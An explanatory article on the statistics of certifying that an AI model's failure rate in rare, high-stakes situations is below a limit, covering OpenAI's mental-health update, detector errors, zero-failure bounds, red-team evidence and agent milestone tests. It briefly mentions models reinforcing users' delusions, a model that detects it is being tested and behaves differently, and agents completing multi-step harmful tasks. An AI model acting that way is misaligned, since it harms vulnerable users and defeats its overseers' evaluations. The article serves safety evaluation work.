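# High-confidence changes to AI behaviour in rare, high-stakes situations

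## Rare situations, failure rates and what a certificate claims

Developers often change how an AI model behaves in rare, high-stakes situations, such as when a user is having a psychotic episode or an AI agent could delete a company's records. A developer may then want to claim, with high confidence, that the model now acts safely in those situations. Ordinary use supplies few relevant cases, so direct testing provides little evidence, and the developer has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as similar situations or earlier versions of the model. Statisticians face a related problem in trials of drugs for rare diseases, where there are too few patients for a conventional trial. Analysts can use their methods, many of them Bayesian, to work out how far data about one group can inform a conclusion about another, and how often that conclusion will be wrong if the groups differ.

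The rare, high-stakes kind of case in which the changed behaviour matters is the *target situation*.

### OpenAI's change of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the model's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives estimates for three target situations.

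| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Cut in undesired responses, real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Cut according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Automated score on hard test cases, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

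The rows do not all measure the same thing. For suicide, the user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The reductions in real use are relative to the 15 August version, whereas the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. Gizmodo used OpenAI's own usage figures, including about 18 billion messages a week, to calculate that even 0.07% of users is about 560,000 people and 0.01% of messages is 1.8 million.

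The table gives three quite different estimates of the improvement for psychosis and mania. Clinicians found a 39% reduction, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in production, and the automated test showed an 89% reduction, with the share of non-compliant answers falling from 73% to 8%. Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built it around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and its error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way also slightly overstates any later model's improvement. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the earlier failures happened by chance, and even an unchanged model would do better on a second run.

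The clinicians' judgements are also noisy. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases. If each clinician errs independently, and equally often in both directions, this implies that each is wrong about 13 to 18% of the time. A single clinician with a 13% error rate would report failures in about 14% of responses from a model that truly fails in 1%. Agreement may well be higher on easier material, and several raters per response would help. But ratings like these can show a large improvement much more easily than they can confirm a low failure rate.

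OpenAI warned that, because the relevant conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that its estimates might change materially.

### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the situation seldom arises, or because the system seldom fails once it has arisen. *Prevalence* is the share of all use in which the target situation occurs. The *conditional failure rate* is how often the system fails, given that the situation has occurred. Multiplied together they give the rate of such failures across all use:

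overall failure rate = prevalence × conditional failure rate

An estimated 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If the model fails in 5% of these, its overall failure rate is only 5 in a million, but at 18 billion messages a week that is 90,000 failures a week, all in conversations with people who may be seriously ill.

The same overall rate can also arise from the opposite mixture, in which the situation makes up 5% of all use and the system fails in it once in 10,000 times. The two situations require different evidence. Cases of the common situation are plentiful, but failures among them are hard to catch. A few hundred cases of the rare situation would quickly expose a 5% failure rate, but they are hard to obtain, because at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 a random sample of 3 million messages contains only about 300.

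Developers can work around low prevalence by writing test cases themselves or by replaying past conversations through the new model. OpenAI gives low prevalence as its reason for not relying on real-world measurements alone. Invented cases are easy to produce, but the developer chooses the mix of easy and hard ones, and the conditional failure rate depends heavily on that mix. The problem is worst when the target situation seldom arises and even a rare failure in it is intolerable, because prevalence and the conditional failure rate are then both small, and the developer has to establish the failure rate from very few genuine cases.

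### Finding the relevant cases

To find 300 relevant messages among 3 million, developers run a detector over all of them, usually a second language model instructed to flag signs of the target situation. Suppose the detector catches every relevant message and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It then produces 300 true flags and about 3,000 false ones, or ten false flags for each true one. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people in trouble.

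In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a detector that flags suicidal thoughts and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of them were employees of the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the detector's verdicts and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector had flagged all six, along with 5 of the other 594. It was therefore right about 99.2% of the irrelevant conversations, but only 6 of its 11 flags were true. If the prevalence were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the same error rates would give about 84 false flags for each true one.

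False flags distort the estimate of prevalence too. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to forbidden content, with a language model as the labeller. If the labeller catches a share *r* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

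measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The correction is only as accurate as the value of *f* used in it. Suppose a detector with perfect recall flags 0.11% of messages. The true prevalence is 0.01% if *f* is 0.10%, 0.02% if *f* is 0.09%, and zero if *f* is 0.11%. Hand-labelling 10,000 harmless messages would hardly distinguish these values of *f*, because one would expect about ten false flags, give or take three. OpenAI's caution about small measurement choices is therefore justified.

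A detector can also miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents in customer transactions, reports a checker that found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. With recall that low, a reported defect rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on how many false alarms one assumes. In one case the checker flagged nothing, and the paper points out that no correction can recover the true rate from such a result.

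For a safety claim, the most misleading effect is on the conditional failure rate. If the model fails in 15 of the 300 relevant messages among the 3,300 flagged, its conditional failure rate is 5%. An analyst who divides the 15 failures by all 3,300 flags gets 0.45%, which makes the system look eleven times safer than it is. A similar problem affects the headline figure for Ash. From 20,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues report 3 failures to offer crisis resources among 800 flagged ones, or 0.38%. A separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of the 800. Clinicians read the other 344 and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of them, which leaves 80 confirmed cases that depended on the chatbot's own answer. The failure rate among those 80 was 3.75%. Both rates are correct, but the lower one also counts the conversations that the classifier caught and those in which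 clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so its denominator is ten times larger.

The cases that a detector misses may also differ from the cases it finds. One Ash user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours. The safety classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot understood them and offered help. A more obscure code could just as easily have been missed by both, and a failure of that sort is never recorded.

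### An improvement and an acceptable rate

All the reductions in failure rates that OpenAI reported in October 2025 are relative. A 65% reduction would take a conditional failure rate of 20% to 7%, or a rate of 2% to 0.7%. Over 1.8 million messages a week, that would leave 126,000 failures in the first case and 12,600 in the second. OpenAI didn't publish the failure rate in real use before or after the change, so its post supports the claim that the change helped, but not that the remaining rate is acceptable.

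A reduction in the failure rate is much easier to establish than the rate itself, because many measurement errors cancel when two rates are compared. If failures among the 3,300 flagged messages fall from 15 to 5, an analyst who divides both counts by the wrong total still finds the right reduction, two thirds, but gets both rates wrong by a factor of eleven. The errors cancel as long as the detector and the mix of conversations stay the same between the two measurements.

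Later reports have the same form. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update for dangers that emerge only gradually, and reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rise from 40% to 60% would fit that description, leaving four failures in ten, but so would a rise from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten. The tests were again internal and built to be difficult.

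Transluce, an outside organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users in crisis. GPT-4o and two other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, and the newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36%. This is strong evidence of improvement across the industry. The rates alone don't establish whether even 2% would be good enough, since many of the invented users were difficult edge cases by design. Somebody also has to decide what rate is tolerable, by weighing the harm of a failure against the good the system does in the same conversations. Statistical methods can only be used to test whether the evidence shows the rate to be below that limit.

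### What a certificate claims

A *certificate* is a claim that a failure rate is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. One example is the claim that the model fails in fewer than 1% of cases when messages show signs of psychosis or mania, with 95% confidence, assuming that the tested messages resemble those of real users. A certificate for the overall failure rate doesn't rule out a high failure rate in rare situations. Clinicians found no failures in the 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, from which Stamatis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that the overall failure rate is at most 0.50%. But only six of those conversations were relevant, and if the chatbot had failed in all six, the observed overall rate would still have been only 1%.

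The 0.50% figure is an *upper confidence bound*. The procedure that calculates it from test data would, over many repetitions of the test, give a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Six cases without a failure give a far weaker bound on the conditional failure rate. If the true rate is *c*, the chance of six successes in a row is (1 − *c*)⁶, which is 94% when *c* is 1% and 53% when *c* is 10%. It falls to 5% when *c* reaches 39%, so the bound is 39%. A useful bound requires hundreds or thousands of relevant cases.

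*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* defines the 95% as a property of the procedure, meaning that 95% of the intervals it produces in the long run will contain the true rate. Any single interval is either right or wrong, so the result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 39%. Even the long-run figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The misreading is common enough that a 1999 study presented a version of it as the correct interpretation, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

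Calculating the probability that the rate is below a limit requires Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with prior knowledge. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the method. The *prior* is a probability distribution for the rate, based on what is known before the study. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results at each possible rate, which for the six clean conversations is (1 − *c*)⁶. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product to give the *posterior*, from which one can calculate a *posterior probability*, such as the probability that the rate is below 10%.

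The prior can matter more than the data. If an analyst starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then six conversations without a failure give a 52% probability that the rate is below 10%. A prior proportional to (1 − *c*)⁴⁸, where *c* is the failure rate, has a mean of 2% and puts that probability at 99.7% after the same six conversations. But it already put the probability at 99.4% before anyone read them, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior.

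The main question about such a prior is therefore where it comes from. The cases that supply its evidence are the *source population*, which the FDA calls the reference population, and the cases that the claim is about are the *target population*. For Ash, the audited conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, while a certificate for the product would have to cover all users. Applying evidence from the source to the target requires a *transport assumption*, the untested premise that what was true of the source also holds for the target. A frequentist certificate, which rests on a confidence bound, also requires this assumption whenever the test cases are not a random sample of the target population. A Bayesian certificate may require it twice, for the data and for the prior.

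According to an FDA podcast on the guidance, Bayesian success criteria in drug trials usually require a high posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is zero, the trial only has to show a high probability that the drug has some benefit. A developer who shows only that a change helped has met the equivalent of this zero-threshold criterion, whereas a certificate sets a threshold for the failure rate that remains after the change.

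*False certification* means issuing a certificate when the true rate exceeds the limit. It corresponds to a type I error in a drug trial, which is approving a drug that does not work. For any system whose true rate is above the limit, a valid frequentist procedure at 95% confidence keeps the risk of false certification to 5% or less. The share of issued certificates that are false can still be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how many of the submitted changes are unsafe. Suppose that developers submit 100 changes, half of them unsafe, and that the procedure passes 5% of the unsafe ones and 40% of the safe ones. It issues 22.5 certificates on average, of which 2.5, or 11%, are false. If 90 of the 100 changes are unsafe, more than half the certificates are false, even though the procedure is just as strict. The detector has the same problem, with irrelevant messages in place of unsafe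 changes. Deciding how far to trust a certificate therefore requires some idea of how often changes of that kind turn out to be safe.

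## What a test record without failures proves

A *clean record* is a series of tests in which the tester saw no failures. Six clean conversations with Ash did not rule out a conditional failure rate as high as 39%. The same calculation in reverse gives the number of clean tests a developer needs for a given certificate.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To certify that the rate is below a limit *L*, the developer needs enough tests that a system exactly at the limit would rarely pass them all. With α as the tolerated risk of false certification, usually 5%, the condition is

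(1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ α, or *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *L*)

A system whose failure rate is above the limit is even less likely to pass than one exactly at the limit, so it is enough to check the limit itself. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% takes 29,956. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/*n*) on the failure rate, at confidence 1 − α.

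When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations. A hundred operations without a death show only that the risk of death is below about 3%. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so showing the same limit takes about 50% more tests, while showing a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

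Allowing one failure raises the requirement for the 1% certificate from 299 tests to 473, and the tester has to choose between the two plans in advance. A tester who stops at 299 if none has failed, and otherwise continues to 473 and accepts one failure, will certify a system with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester also cannot repair a fault and continue the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

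Systems that meet the 1% limit often fail to earn the certificate too. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A developer who wants a good chance of earning the certificate this way therefore needs a system with a failure rate of about a tenth of the limit.

### How far a clean record should shift belief

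Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean record by its *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the record if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. If the dangerous failure rate is *p* and the acceptable one is a fraction *r* of it, then

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

A clean record on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is strong evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean record if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability if it is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the posterior odds. If the dangerous failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 50% chance that the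 model is dangerous to 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls from 50% to 7%.

Setting the ratio equal to a threshold τ and solving for *p* gives the lowest dangerous rate against which *N* clean tests can provide evidence of that strength:

lowest rate ≈ −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*))

Kaur assumes that 100,000 tests is the most anyone could feasibly run, and requires only that a clean record halve the odds (*r* = 1/2). The boundary is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for failures rarer than that, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

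The boundary depends heavily on these choices. Halving the odds is a weak requirement. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, τ has to be 0.01, and the boundary rises to about 1 in 11,000. Running a million tests instead of 100,000 would lower the boundary tenfold. Comparing the dangerous system with a perfect one, instead of with one that is half as dangerous, would only halve it.

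The chance that a system passes every test, calculated by Kaur for several true failure rates, shows the same limit in another way.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

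A model that fails in 0.1% of cases would have a 59.4% chance of a clean record on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Kaur calls these false-certification probabilities, which is accurate if an evaluator treats a clean record as proof that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the evaluator instead claims only that a clean record on AdvBench shows a rate below 0.57%, the risk of false certification is the usual 5%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for a clean record to certify a rate below 0.14%.

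Kaur also compares a clean record with a record containing one failure. For rare failures the single failure is the stronger evidence, and the two are equally strong when the dangerous rate is

*p* ≈ ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*))

For 520 tests and a safer system that fails half as often as the dangerous one (*r* = 1/2), a clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is 0.133%. At a dangerous rate of 0.01%, a clean record multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.03, while one failure divides them by 1.95. Above 0.133%, the clean record is the stronger evidence. Above about 0.27%, even exactly one failure in 520 tests favours the safer system, because the dangerous one would be expected to fail more often. A failure that the evaluator can reproduce also proves that the model can fail in that way, and no clean record can prove that it can't.

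### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Engineers reached a more general version of this conclusion in the early 1990s, as airliners came to rely on software for their controls. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

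In the same year, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets such a requirement. They treat the software as a *black box*, meaning that testers see only whether each output is right. They assume that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure, independently of the others, and that the tests reproduce real operating conditions. They also assume that testing takes about as long as real use and that only a few copies of the system are available. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reaching 95% confidence from a record without failures would take three times as long.

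Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. The observer therefore needs to see 10⁹ hours without failure to give the system a 50% chance of surviving another 10⁹. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it before testing.

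Both papers then examine ways to avoid so much testing. One is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate had fallen with each of six repairs. According to the trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. Joint failures at a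 rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would probably not show up in a century of testing, yet that rate could be over 300 times higher than the one calculated by assuming independence.

A development method's past success gives only limited confidence in the next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* past projects, an observer who began with no opinion of it should put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they say the improvement is too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

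The arithmetic is sound, so whether the conclusion applies to AI depends on the premises.

### How many tests are feasible

Nobody has set a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for most AI systems. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major regulatory framework for AI states an acceptable failure probability. The conditional failure rate also resembles a different engineering measure, the *probability of failure on demand*, which is used for equipment that has to act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In 1991, draft guidance for the British nuclear industry accepted no claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. By the zero-failure bound, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

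Developers can run that many tests on a language model, because they can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for the situation to arise naturally. Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception. In their example, a system receives one input a month but each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing it to the aviation standard would take about 16 days. They set the exception aside because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. But it fits a rare target situation well, provided the developer can generate realistic cases of that situation.

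*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile as a plausible target for autonomous vehicles. By the rule of three, showing that vehicles meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a death. The paper uses prior knowledge to reduce the driving needed. For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes steering the model so that fewer samples are needed to find rare harmful outputs.

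Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after two decades. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence it allows, and that they had never proposed the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers had attributed to them. Because cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, the main doubts were now about the test environment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. The same has happened with language models, where generating 30,000 answers is easy but getting clinicians to read them is hard.

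### Independent tests

Test prompts often come in families, written from one template or paraphrased from one another, and a model that handles one member well will probably handle the rest. Kaur corrects for this with a standard adjustment, the *design effect*. For families of *m* prompts with a correlation of ρ, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 299 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

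*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds that models sometimes give harmful answers to a prompt that they usually handle safely, and concludes that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk. Testing once can miss that a particular prompt is dangerous. But one answer to each of 299 randomly drawn prompts is a valid test of the average failure rate across the population of prompts, because both the prompt and the model's answer to it are sampled at random each time.

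Suppose a model always fails in 5% of situations and never in the others. A tester who collects 100 answers to each of three random prompts, 300 in all, has an 86% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead collects one answer to each of 299 random prompts, that chance is less than one in four million.

A developer who controls the test environment can make the tests independent. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) evaluate control software trained by trial and error, restarting the simulator for every test with a new random starting state and new random noise. When human experts try to break a model, independent trials are harder to count because the experts adapt each prompt to the previous answer. Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

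That one trial can still provide strong evidence. If an expert would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful attempt shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If dangerous models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The expert's success rates here are illustrative, and a certificate would need measured rates for both models known to be dangerous and acceptable ones. Developers almost never report these.

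### Representative cases

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of cases tested. Suppose 2% of real target situations are of a kind the test omits, such as users who write in a private code. After 299 clean tests, the bound is 1% for the other 98%, but the model might fail in all the omitted cases, so the overall bound is about 3%. More tests of the same kind will never bring the overall bound below 2%.

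The omitted share is hard to estimate, but some evidence suggests that it is large for existing benchmarks. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl cite a finding that even minor changes to the wording of harmful requests make leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases.

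Deliberately difficult test cases are a partial remedy. If they are harder than real cases in every respect, a clean record on them gives a conservative estimate of the model's reliability. In practice, test writers make cases harder in the ways they think of, and the model may fail in other ways. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Then even exact copies of real conversations would not be representative.

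### Scoring errors

A checker that misses failures makes a clean record easier to obtain. If it catches a share *s* of failures, *n* clean tests limit only the rate of detected failures, *s* × *p*, so the bound on the true failure rate *p* is about 3/(*sn*). With a checker that catches a fifth of failures, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, 299 clean tests show that the true rate is below 5% instead of 1%. Getting the limit back to 1% would take about 1,500 clean tests.

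False alarms have the opposite effect. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of good answers as failures, a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If reviewers then re-examine only the reported failures, they will correct false alarms, but they will also excuse some real failures and leave missed ones hidden. A fairer procedure would also re-examine a sample of the answers that passed.

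Testers have to settle on a definition of failure before they start, because changing it changes the failure rate they measure. The definition also has to include failing to do the task. GS and colleagues count a test as failed if the system breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, since a policy that ends every episode immediately would otherwise look perfectly safe. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide could pass every test for harmful advice and be of no use to someone in danger.

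### Tasks with several steps

If one failure anywhere in a long interaction is enough to cause harm, the risk grows with each turn. A model that fails in 1% of turns, independently, has a 39% chance of failing at least once in a 50-turn conversation. To certify that fewer than 1% of such conversations contain a failure, a developer could test 299 whole conversations or about 15,000 separate turns without seeing a failure. Both tests use nearly the same amount of text, but testing whole conversations does not require the turns to be independent.

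The arithmetic changes when an AI agent must complete several steps to cause harm, such as obtaining a password, disabling the backups and then deleting a company's records. Evaluators often test each stage, or *milestone*, separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. A clean record then means that the agent never got past any milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record implies about an agent that can try many times.

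In their main example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, as two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models did in a 2024 evaluation. They require 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If the success rate *p* is the same at every milestone, the chance of failing all 40 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, this must be at least 2.5%, so *p* is at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones is then at most *p*⁴, or 1 in 16,600. Unequal success rates cannot raise this limit.

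An analyst who calculated a separate 97.5% bound for each milestone would get 31% from ten attempts. Multiplying the four bounds would give 1 in 110, about 150 times higher than the bound from treating the record as a whole. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining cautious bounds compounds their pessimism.

The number of attempts the agent can safely have depends on whether it keeps its progress after an unsuccessful one. If each unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Over 169 attempts, such a run could end at any of 166 points, and 166 chances of 1 in 16,600 add up to 1%. The record therefore supports 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports just 10 attempts.

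The gap widens quickly with more testing:

| Milestones | Unsuccessful attempts at each | Attempts supported if progress is lost | Attempts supported if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

For a small per-attempt success rate *p*, the chance of completing *k* milestones in *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*ᵏ if setbacks erase all progress and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if they erase none. Doubling the tests halves *p*, which multiplies the permitted attempts by about 2ᵏ in the first case but only doubles them in the second. Checkpoints that save some progress give results in between. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the agent can save its work, and a developer who prevents it from doing so can justify many more attempts with the same test record.

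All these figures depend on the transport assumption that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of success at that milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. An agent could exceed the measured rate if it learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the evaluators prepared. The figures also assume that the agent has no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

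Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can greatly understate the chance of completing a task if the steps share a cause of success. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent finds a leaked password that makes every step succeed, and in the rest every step fails. Separate tests would put the success rate at 1% for each step. For a task with two steps and two attempts, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100. Testing complete campaigns would avoid the error, but the zero-failure bound would then require 368 campaigns without a success, instead of 40 single attempts.

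## Update rules that reject a change when evidence is short

A developer can set a rule in advance that keeps the old version of an AI system unless the evidence for the new one passes a set test. Without such a rule, a developer who judges each update separately may be tempted to lower the standard when a promising one falls short. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, have built such rules into the learning algorithm.

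### Split, choose, test, accept or reject

In this field a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe an algorithm for which the user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea from performance to any measure of harm that a user can define, and published a fuller version as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If *D* is the data, *a*(*D*) the version that algorithm *a* produces from them, and *g* a measure of harm that is positive when the harm is unacceptable, the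 algorithm must satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For a limit on the conditional failure rate, *g* is the failure rate minus the limit, and δ is the tolerated risk of certifying a change whose failure rate exceeds the limit. As with a confidence bound, the probability describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions with fresh data.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set. The 2015 algorithm puts a fifth of the data in the training set and the rest in the test set.
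2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate. The search favours versions that look likely to pass the test, not just those that look best.
3. Use the test set to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and keep the existing version.

The split matters because a search over many versions will find some that look safe by luck. If an algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and returned whichever passed, its error rate could reach 2δ. With 100 unacceptable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly pass. A developer who retrains after every rejection and tests again on the same cases runs the same risk.

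According to *AI Safety*, a web page by the UMass Amherst research group, "No Solution Found" can mean either that the user asked for something impossible or that they demanded high confidence from too little data.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, for whom too much insulin before a meal causes dangerously low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often did. The Seldonian algorithm could improve the treatment after one to five months of data, or about 30 to 150 cases if each day counts as one. But every day gave a graded measurement of the harm, whereas most days of ordinary chatbot use contain very few cases of a rare target situation.

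### Judging a new version from old records

Testing a candidate on real patients or users exposes them to the risk that the test is supposed to rule out. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh instead calculate a bound on a new policy's performance from records of older ones. Their policy-improvement algorithm does this by *importance weighting*, which counts each record according to how much more likely the new policy was to produce it:

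weight = product, over all steps, of (new probability of the action ÷ old probability)

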